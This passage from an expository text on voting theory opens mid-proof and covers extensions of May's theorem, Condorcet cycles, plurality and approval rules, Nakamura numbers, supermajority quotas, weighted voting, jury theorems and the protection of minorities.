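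For the proof, let W be the strict Condorcet winner and suppose the rule chooses some rival of W, whether or not it also chooses W.

1. The rule must choose at least two rivals. If it chose only one, Nash independence would require the same choice when only that rival and W were available. But May's theorem leaves only W in that case.
2. Every voter must rank at least one chosen rival above W and at least one below. Otherwise some voter would have all the chosen rivals on the same side of W. That voter could raise the lowest of them above the others without passing W. By positive responsiveness, only one rival would remain, which step 1 rules out.
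3. The rule must therefore choose at least three rivals. With only two, every voter would rank W between them. The voters who prefer one rival to W would be exactly those who prefer W to the other, so W could not beat both.
4. But one voter can reduce the number to two. Among the chosen rivals above W, the voter raises the lowest to the top, which eliminates the others above W. The voter then raises the lowest remaining rival to just below W, which eliminates the others below W.

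No rival passes W in any of these changes, so W remains the strict Condorcet winner throughout, and step 4 contradicts step 3.

### When no rule is left

The four conditions conflict once the rule must also cover profiles in which one voter could create a strict Condorcet winner by raising one alternative. With strict rankings, no rule satisfies all four if there are at least four voters and three alternatives, or at least three voters and four alternatives. If voters may be indifferent, the conflict already arises with three voters and three alternatives.

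Four voters show the conflict. Two rank the alternatives A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B 3–1, B beats C 3–1, and A ties with C 2–2. May's theorem requires majority rule for each pair, and every possible choice from the three then fails:

- If the rule chooses only A, it must also choose only A from A and C, but these tie.
- If it chooses only B, or both A and B, it must make the same choice from A and B, but A wins that vote 3–1.
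- If its choice includes C, let one of the first two voters move C to the top. By positive responsiveness, the rule must now choose C alone. It must then also choose C alone from B and C, but these now tie 2–2.

Two small cases are exceptions. With two voters, the rule that chooses every alternative that loses to no other satisfies all four conditions. With three voters, three alternatives and strict rankings, so does the top cycle, which is the smallest set of alternatives whose members each beat everything outside it. In the three-voter Condorcet cycle, the top cycle contains all three alternatives, and any voter who raises one of them makes that alternative the strict Condorcet winner.

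Weakening the conditions allows some rules but does not single one out. If monotonicity replaces positive responsiveness, a group can choose the top cycle, every alternative that some voter ranks first, or all the alternatives. If the Chernoff condition replaces Nash independence instead, an alternative chosen from a set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The group can then choose every alternative that loses to no other, provided at least one exists. If none exists, any alternative the group chooses loses to some other. The Chernoff condition would require the rule to choose the loser from that pair, which contradicts May's theorem.

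### When a ballot names only one alternative

The conflict disappears if ballots contain less information. Goodin and List let each voter name one alternative or abstain, and prove that plurality rule is then the only anonymous, neutral and positively responsive rule. Under plurality rule, the alternative with the most votes wins, and if several alternatives share the highest number of votes, they tie.

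The vote-switching argument for two alternatives still works. If A won or tied for the win with three votes while B had five, two of B's supporters could make A the only winner by switching to it. But the switch exchanges the counts of A and B, so by neutrality B must have been the only winner before it, which is a contradiction. Therefore only alternatives with the most votes can win, and by neutrality they tie if there are several.

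Goodin and List call their result a conditional defence, because it supports plurality rule only for groups that already use such ballots. These ballots hide cycles and can also hide a Condorcet winner. In an example by Fishburn that Goodin and List quote, 34 of 100 voters rank the alternatives A, B, C, 33 rank them B, C, A, and 33 rank them C, B, A. Plurality rule elects A, although B would beat A 66–34 and C 67–33.

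Positive responsiveness is also a much weaker condition when each voter names only one alternative. If voters submit full rankings, plurality rule violates it, because when A and B tie for the most first places, a voter whose favourite is C can move A above B without breaking the tie.

If voters may approve any number of alternatives, anonymity is no longer enough. A rule could divide each person's vote equally among the alternatives they approve and still satisfy all three conditions. Goodin and List therefore require the result to stay the same when voters exchange their votes on one alternative and keep their votes on the others. With this stronger condition, the only rule left is approval voting, which elects the alternative with the most approvals.

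Krukowski shows that reducibility to subsocieties and Pareto optimality can again replace positive responsiveness when each ballot names one alternative. He calls the resulting rule majority rule, but it is plurality rule. With exactly three alternatives, he also requires that an alternative cannot win when only the other two receive votes. With four or more, neutrality already rules out such a win, because when only two alternatives receive votes, at least two others have none and nothing distinguishes them.

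### Which rule works for the most kinds of preferences?

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin return to full rankings but restrict which rankings voters may have. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, they ask for which sets of rankings a rule satisfies five conditions:

- **Pareto:** The rule never chooses an alternative if everybody prefers another available one.
- **Anonymity and neutrality:** These have their usual meaning.
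- **Independence:** A winner still wins when other alternatives are removed, as in the Chernoff condition.
- **Generic decisiveness:** There is exactly one winner, except when the numbers on the two sides of some pair are in one of finitely many exact ratios, such as 1 to 1.

With at least three alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions for every possible set of rankings. Majority rule, which here means choosing the Condorcet winner, satisfies them exactly when the allowed rankings contain no Condorcet cycle. These results assume a continuum of voters, so that exact ties are negligible.

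Dasgupta and Maskin find similar tests for plurality rule and the Borda count. With three alternatives there are six strict rankings and 63 non-empty sets of rankings, so we can count the sets that pass each test.

| Rule | Requirement for every three alternatives | Sets that pass, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | The rankings contain no Condorcet cycle | 48 |
| Plurality | One alternative is never first | 36 |
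| Borda count | One alternative always has the same position | 15 |

The six rankings form two cycles of three. A set of rankings passes the test for majority rule if it omits at least one ranking from each cycle, so 7 × 7 = 49 sets pass, including the empty set.

Majority rule satisfies the five conditions for every set of rankings for which plurality rule or the Borda count does. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that the same is true when majority rule is compared with any other voting rule, for any number of alternatives. If the other rule differs from majority rule on a profile where majority rule works and no exceptional ratio occurs, there is also a set of rankings for which majority rule satisfies the conditions and the other rule doesn't.

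This conclusion depends on all the conditions. Without independence, plurality rule and the Borda count satisfy the other conditions for every set of rankings. Without decisiveness, the two-thirds rule does as well as simple majority.

The restriction on rankings is also stronger than requiring a Condorcet winner. The seven voters in Fishburn's example include a complete cycle (B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A), yet B is a strict Condorcet winner. Horan and colleagues' theorem covers this profile because it restricts whole profiles instead of individual rankings. In a large electorate, a few people are likely to hold almost any ranking, so ruling out all cycles is a demanding condition.

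### Strategy-proofness as a condition

Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, add the requirement that no group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Any rule that satisfies all the conditions for some set of rankings must then be majority rule, meaning that it chooses the Condorcet winner except in special cases such as exact ties.

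With two alternatives, the smaller side again cannot win if no group can gain by switching its votes. If B won with 40% support, A would also win with 40%. Then, when 60% of voters prefer B, 20% of the voters could switch from B to A and make B win. With more than two alternatives, suppose the rule chooses B although a majority prefers A. By independence, it must also choose B when only A and B are available, which leads to the same contradiction.

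Coordinating 20% of an electorate is difficult, but Dasgupta and Maskin show that the theorem holds even if only arbitrarily small groups can misreport. They start with nearly equal divisions, where a small group is enough, and extend the result in small steps.

The theorem assumes that voters can submit only the allowed rankings, even when they misreport. If they can submit any ranking, a group could create a cycle. In that case, Dasgupta and Maskin have the rule choose at random from the top cycle, and prove that it remains strategy-proof. They count a group as gaining only if all its members consider every alternative that might be drawn better than the original winner. This definition makes strategy-proofness easier to satisfy, because some voters would accept a small risk of a worse result for a good chance of a better one.

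### Alternatives on a line

Single-peakedness is a familiar restriction on preferences that rules out cycles. The alternatives lie on a line, and each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. No voter then ranks the middle one of any three alternatives last. A Condorcet cycle cannot occur, because it would require each of the three to be ranked last by some voter.

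Duggan proves a version of May's theorem in this setting without assuming positive responsiveness. If preferences are also strict, a rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto condition and transitivity if and only if it is majority rule and the number of voters is odd. Transitivity requires that if the group finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it also finds A at least as good as C.

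Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, show that majority rule can violate transitivity when the number of voters is even. If half the voters rank the alternatives A, B, C and the other half B, C, A, then A ties with both B and C. Transitivity would require B and C to tie as well, but everybody prefers B to C.

Higher quotas cause the same problem even when the number of voters is odd. Suppose there are five voters and a win requires four votes. Two voters rank the alternatives A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. B beats C 4–1, but A ties with both because only three voters prefer each of them to A. Transitivity therefore excludes this rule, as positive responsiveness does with two alternatives.

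### Winning coalitions and the Nakamura number

If voters may rank the alternatives in any order, a simple game's winning coalitions determine how many alternatives there can be before cycles become possible. A beats B if every member of some winning coalition prefers A to B. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. It is infinite if some voter belongs to every winning coalition, as every voter does under unanimity.

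The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no voter in common. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that, for a finite set of alternatives, some alternative always remains unbeaten if and only if there are fewer alternatives than this number. In a cycle of k alternatives, each beats the next because all members of some winning coalition prefer it. No voter can belong to all k coalitions, since that voter's own preferences would form a cycle. So k must be at least the Nakamura number.

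Conversely, k winning coalitions with no common member can produce a cycle among k alternatives A₁, …, Aₖ arranged in a circle. Each voter is missing from at least one coalition, say coalition j. Suppose that voter ranks Aⱼ₊₁ first, follows the circle from there, and ranks Aⱼ last. The voter then prefers every alternative except Aⱼ to the next one in the circle. All members of coalition i therefore prefer Aᵢ to the next alternative, so Aᵢ beats it, and this gives a cycle. Any further alternatives can go at the bottom of every ranking.

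For a quota q below n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q) rounded up, written ⌈n/(n − q)⌉. A coalition of q voters leaves out n − q of them. For k such coalitions to have no common member, each of the n voters must be left out of at least one, which is possible exactly when k(n − q) ≥ n. The Nakamura number is the smallest k that satisfies this inequality.

| Rule | Voters | Quota | Nakamura number | Most alternatives without cycles |
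|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Simple majority | 5 | 3 | ⌈5/2⌉ = 3 | 2 |
| At least two thirds | 99 | 66 | 99/33 = 3 | 2 |
| More than two thirds | 100 | 67 | ⌈100/33⌉ = 4 | 3 |

Simple majority has a Nakamura number of 3 for every number of voters from three up, except four. With four voters, a majority leaves out at most one person, so a cycle needs at least four alternatives. The four voters in the earlier example therefore have an unbeaten alternative, A. But A only ties with C, and the conditions of Horan and colleagues still conflict.

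To guarantee an unbeaten alternative among m, the quota must be more than (m − 1)/m of the voters, so more than two thirds for three alternatives and more than three quarters for four. Raising the quota reduces the number of pairwise wins, so several alternatives may be unbeaten. For example, all three are unbeaten under unanimity in the three-voter Condorcet cycle.

All self-dual games except dictatorships have a Nakamura number of 3. Any two winning coalitions share a member, so the number is at least 3. Some winning coalition S would lose without one of its members, i. The voters outside S then win together with i, and this coalition shares only i with S. Since i is not a dictator, a third winning coalition excludes i, so the three have no common member and the number is exactly 3. Every neutral, monotone and resolute rule for two alternatives except dictatorship, including the nine-voter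 district rule, therefore produces cycles for some rankings of three alternatives.

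## When is there reason to give up one of the symmetries?

With two alternatives, majority votes cannot form cycles, so the main objections to majority rule concern fairness. May's theorem shows what follows from anonymity and neutrality, but people still have to decide whether a voting rule should treat all voters equally and whether it should treat both alternatives equally.

The theorem also assumes that a ballot shows only which alternative a voter prefers. Suppose a new road would benefit 60 residents by 1 unit each and harm the other 40 by 5 units each. Majority rule approves the road 60–40, although the losses total 200 units and the gains only 60. May's conditions give no grounds for objecting to this result, because every binary voting rule ignores how much the 40 stand to lose.

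### How often do voters get the result they voted for?

In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae proposed judging a voting rule by each voter's chance of getting the result they voted for. This criterion suits people choosing a rule for future decisions before they know which side they will be on. The Rae–Taylor theorem, named after Rae and Michael Taylor, assumes that everybody votes honestly for one side or the other, and that all voters are equally likely to support a proposal, independently of each other. Under these assumptions, no anonymous rule gives voters a better chance than simple majority.

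Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give a short proof of a more general result. Majority rule always chooses the larger side, so no other rule gives more voters their way in any profile. It therefore maximises voters' average chance of getting their way, whatever the probabilities of the profiles. If the voters are alike and the rule is anonymous, every voter's chance equals this average.

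The table shows the chances for five voters who each support a change with probability 1/2.

| Rule | Each voter's chance | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Change needs four votes | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Change needs all five votes | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Dictatorship | 100% for the dictator, 50% for the others | 60% |

The theorem does not require the rule to be neutral, but its measure of success has a similar symmetry, because blocking an unwanted change counts as much as getting a wanted one. The measure also gives every voter's success the same weight. Someone who rejects either assumption may have reason to prefer another rule.

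### Should the status quo have an advantage?

Neutrality is hard to reject in a vote between two candidates, but easier to reject when one alternative is to leave things as they are. For this reason, Gafni does not require neutrality in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the size of the majority required should depend on the importance of the question. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock emphasised full consent, especially for constitutional choices. If a change needs unanimous support, anyone who expects to lose by it can block it.

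A more precise argument for a higher quota is that changes may hurt their opponents more than they help their supporters. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, give the best quota when all voters have the same chances of gaining or losing. Let G be the average gain of a supporter and L the average loss of an opponent. With k supporters among n voters, the expected total benefit is kG − (n − k)L, which is positive when

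k/n > L/(G + L).

If losses are on average twice as large as gains, a change should therefore need more than two thirds of the votes, while a simple majority should be enough if they are equally large.

If gains are larger than losses, the resulting quota is below half. Barberà and Jackson point out that an equally divided group could then adopt a change, repeal it and adopt it again, because each half has enough votes to replace whatever is in force. This cannot happen with decisions that nobody can reverse, such as a declaration of war.

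People also defend supermajority requirements as a protection for minorities. Under a two-thirds rule, any group with more than a third of the votes can block a change that would harm it. The political scientist Anthony McGann replies that such a rule protects the status quo, whoever benefits from it. A minority that suffers under existing laws needs more allies to change them than it would under majority rule. In the United States Senate, for example, the supermajority required to end debate helped opponents of civil rights laws block them.

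A high quota can even leave everybody dissatisfied. Suppose five people require unanimity, and each proposal has exactly one opponent, who is equally likely to be any of them. Every proposal fails, so each person gets their way only one time in five. They would all do better under a rule that always gave the opposite result. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* shows that the weighted majority rules that never tie are exactly the rules that guarantee that at least one voter succeeds more than half the time, whatever the probabilities of the profiles. The only anonymous rule among them is simple majority with an odd number of voters.

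Gafni describes groups that gave up unanimity because it blocked too many proposals. The Treaty of Lisbon, for instance, moved many areas of European Union policy to qualified majority voting. A supermajority rule can be made formally neutral by declaring a tie when neither side reaches the quota, but this would not have helped, since existing law normally stays in force after a tie.

### Should people with more at stake have more votes?

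The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that equal consideration of people's interests requires equal power over collective decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, reply that equal power lets small interests override large ones when stakes differ. They propose making each person's power proportional to their stake in the decision. This still means one vote each in general elections, where they consider stakes roughly equal. It also explains why towns decide local matters without consulting the rest of the country.

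They support the proposal with a theorem about weighted majority rule. If each voter's weight is the size of their gain or loss, and everybody votes for their own interests, the heavier side has more to gain in total. In the road example, the 40 opponents have a combined weight of 200 against the supporters' 60, so the road loses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version can also give extra weight to people who are worse off. With three or more alternatives, it produces no cycles, because every comparison follows the same totals.

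The weights are hard to find, and they change with every decision. Voters asked to state their own stakes have an incentive to exaggerate them. An official who knew what everybody would gain or lose could choose the better alternative without a vote. The theorem is therefore most useful when people know how much a decision affects each voter but not which side each will prefer.

Azrieli and colleagues study how far an anonymous rule can take stakes into account despite this problem. In their model, voters report how much they would gain or lose from a reform. These values are independent, and everybody knows how likely each voter is to have each value. The rule must depend only on the list of reports, and reporting honestly must be in each voter's interest on average if the others are honest.

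With two voters, either requiring one supporter for the reform or requiring both always maximises the expected total benefit. With three or more, a rule that uses the strength of preferences can sometimes do better than every quota. In the paper's example, two voters each gain 10 or lose 100 with equal probability, while the third gains or loses 1. The best quota is unanimity, since a single high-stakes opponent would lose far more than the others gain. Its expected benefit is (10 + 10 + 1)/8, or about 2.6.

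The better rule also approves the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which raises the expected benefit to 5. To discourage misreporting, it also approves the reform after two lists of reports that never occur if everybody is honest: 1, 1 and −100; and −100 from all three voters. The third voter then has no influence on average, because the reform passes with probability 1/4 whatever that voter reports. The rule has the same effect as letting the other two decide together, but it is defined without naming them. The full proof gives every voter a small chance of each value, which changes these numbers only slightly.

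This example weakens the objection that anonymity prevents any allowance for unequal stakes. But the rule depends on exact knowledge of the probabilities, and approval after three reports of −100 would be hard to justify to voters. Such rules would be impossible if honest reporting had to be each voter's best choice whatever the others report.

### Should better-informed voters have more votes?

John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they would judge public questions better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this scheme, although they accept unequal votes in principle. The mathematical case for weighting votes by competence concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty.

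Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 supports equal votes when everybody is equally competent. If an odd number of voters are each right with the same probability p above 1/2, independently of each other, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the group grows. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves this by adding two voters at a time. The new voters can change the result only if the previous majority was a single vote. They correct a wrong majority if both are right and overturn a correct one if both are wrong. The first event is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second, so the new voters help more often than they harm.

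With equal competence, and if both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, simple majority also makes fewer errors than any other rule, as *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem (2020)* shows. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best rule for unequal competence. It is a weighted majority in which a voter who is right with probability p has weight

ln(p/(1 − p)).

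The weights come from comparing how likely the observed votes are under each answer. If the first alternative is right, each supporter i has voted correctly, with probability pᵢ, and each opponent has made a mistake, with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the second is right, these probabilities switch. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore the product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the supporters, divided by the same product over the opponents. The first alternative is more likely to be right when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, in which voter i has weight log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). A voter who is right half the time has weight 0.

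Suppose five voters have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first has weight ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and each of the others has ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Together the four weigh only 1.62, so the first voter always decides, and the group is right 90% of the time. Under simple majority, the group is right if the first voter and at least two others are right, or if the first is wrong and at least three others are right:

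0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 ≈ 0.79.

The best rule here is a dictatorship of the first voter. If the first voter's probability were 0.8, their weight would fall to 1.39, and the other four could outvote them by all voting the same way. The group would then be right 80.5% of the time, compared with 75% under simple majority.

These gains depend on knowing who is competent. If the supposed expert is really right only 60% of the time, a majority of the five does better, at 68%. Weights also matter less in large groups. A majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time, which is better than the expert alone. But independence is a strong assumption, since people who read the same newspapers tend to make the same mistakes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem (2021)* treats it as an open question whether one may invoke the theorem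 without evidence that its conclusion is likely to hold.

The same calculation gives a reason to drop neutrality when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that jurors are each right with probability 0.6, that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The jury should convict only if guilt is more than ten times as likely as innocence. Each additional vote in the lead for conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, so the jury needs a lead of at least six votes to convict. That is 9–3 in a jury of 12 but only 53–47 in a jury of 100. When mistakes differ in severity, the rule should therefore require a fixed lead, rather than the fixed share of the votes that suits unequal gains and losses.

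### Should representatives of more people have more votes?

If every representative has one vote but some represent many more people than others, a rule that is anonymous among representatives treats citizens unequally. Weighting the representatives' votes can correct this. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* finds that weights in the European Union's Treaty of Nice grew roughly as the 0.48th power of population, which is close to the square root.

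Lionel Penrose argued that a representative's influence should be proportional to √n, where n is the population of their country. If everybody votes by tossing a coin, a citizen's chance of deciding their country's position is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the representative's influence makes up for this. A country with 16 times the population should therefore have four times the influence. If the citizens of each country mostly share the same interests, the argument fails, and influence in proportion to population is more natural.

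*The Perversity of Weighted Voting* objects that weighting representatives by population violates monotonicity and participation, the principle that voting should not hurt the side one supports. Suppose two districts have representatives who follow their local majority, and each representative's weight is the number of voters in the district. The first district has ten voters, all in favour of a proposal. The second has nine, of whom seven are against. The proposal passes 10–9. If two more supporters vote in the second district, its majority is still against, but its weight rises to 11, so the proposal fails.

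*Weighted Representative Democracy* (Pivato and Soh Voutsa, 2019) proposes letting each voter choose any legislator and giving each legislator a voting weight equal to the number of voters who chose them. The two extra supporters in this example could then choose a legislator who agrees with them, so the problem would not arise. Legislators have unequal votes under this system, but all citizens are still treated alike.

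### Would a group vote to keep its own rule?

Barberà and Jackson ask which quotas a group would keep if its members could vote to change them. Each member knows how likely everyone is to support future changes and prefers the quota most likely to produce the outcomes they want. A quota is self-stable if no proposal to replace it with another can attract the number of votes that the existing quota requires.

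If all members are equally likely to support change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This is true even if everyone opposes 99% of changes, because however the votes divide, a member who is no different from the others is more likely to be on the larger side.

Differences between members can make majority rule unstable. Suppose four of ten members support 1% of changes and the other six support 99%. The four prefer a quota of eight, and the six prefer a quota of four. Under simple majority, the six have just enough votes to lower the quota to four, but the four can then raise it again. Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable.

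Some groups have no self-stable quota. In another example, three of five members support change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. The first three would lower a quota of three to two, and the last two would then raise it back to three. The first four would lower a quota of four, and everybody would reject quotas of one and five.

A separate rule for amendments avoids this. If a group uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule, the arrangement is always self-stable, because a quota that everybody preferred would raise the average chance of success, which the Rae–Taylor argument rules out. An easier amendment rule can make the arrangement unstable. In California, school bonds needed two thirds of the votes, but a simple majority could change this requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55%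 with 53.4% of the vote.

Gafni allows members to believe that their votes are connected, for example because some of them usually agree. For anonymous, monotone and non-constant rules with an odd number n of voters, the answer depends on these beliefs, which all voters share:

| Beliefs | Indifferent voters | Self-stable quotas |
|---|---|---|
| At least one possible belief | may vote either way | every quota above (n + 1)/3 |
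| All equally likely to support change, independently | keep the current rule | simple majority only |
| Every possible belief | keep the current rule | simple majority if n = 3, otherwise none |

The last result is the most damaging for majority rule. Suppose five voters expect three equally likely proposals. Voters 4 and 5 support all of them, while voters 1, 2 and 3 each support a different one. Every proposal passes 3–2, so these last three voters each lose two times out of three. They are a majority, and they would vote to raise the quota to four, because every proposal would then fail and each of these voters would win two times out of three.

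Gafni finds that, without anonymity, dictatorship is the only self-stable rule among those that correspond to simple games, if everybody votes by tossing a coin. This result depends heavily on how voters act when they are indifferent between two rules. Under simple majority among three people, two of them could switch to a rule that passes any proposal with support from either of the two. Each would still get their way 75% of the time, so neither gains from the change, but Gafni counts majority rule as unstable because they might make it. If indifferent voters keep the current rule, majority rule among three voters is self-stable under every shared belief. A dictatorship is stable because the dictator already wins every vote, so stability is not evidence of fairness.

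### Permanent minorities

Suppose that 60 members of a group always vote together against the other 40. Under majority rule, the 60 win every vote. Anonymity doesn't rule this out, since any other 60 members voting together would also win. The Rae–Taylor theorem doesn't protect the minority either, because majority rule maximises the average chance of success, which is 60% here, regardless of how success is distributed among members.

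Letting a randomly chosen voter decide would give each member of the majority a 60% chance of getting their way and each member of the minority a 40% chance. Ben Saunders has defended such lotteries as compatible with democracy. However, the average chance across all voters would fall to 52%, and a single eccentric voter would decide some questions.

Another approach is to connect several decisions. *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) proposes two rounds of voting, in which people's weights in the second round depend on the outcome of the first. If those who lost the first vote count for more in the second, a minority can sometimes win. Such a procedure can still be anonymous as a whole, because the weights depend on how people voted rather than who they are.

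Defenders of majority rule reply that bargaining already has a similar effect. McGann argues that when a group decides many questions, the losers on one can join the winning coalition on another. A minority can trade its votes on questions it cares little about for others' votes on the questions it cares about most. This lets strength of preference affect decisions while everyone's vote counts equally. But it works only if the majority sometimes divides, and the 60 in this example always vote together. Saunders agrees that majority rule may protect minorities better than supermajority rules do, but doubts that it helps the smallest minorities much.

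A different reply is to limit what the majority may decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive individual rights from their principle of proportional power. If only one person has a stake in a decision, such as what to believe or where to live, that person should make it alone. Majority rule can then govern the questions in which everybody has a similar stake. This does not help a minority that loses every vote on those shared questions, and the group must still agree on which questions are shared.
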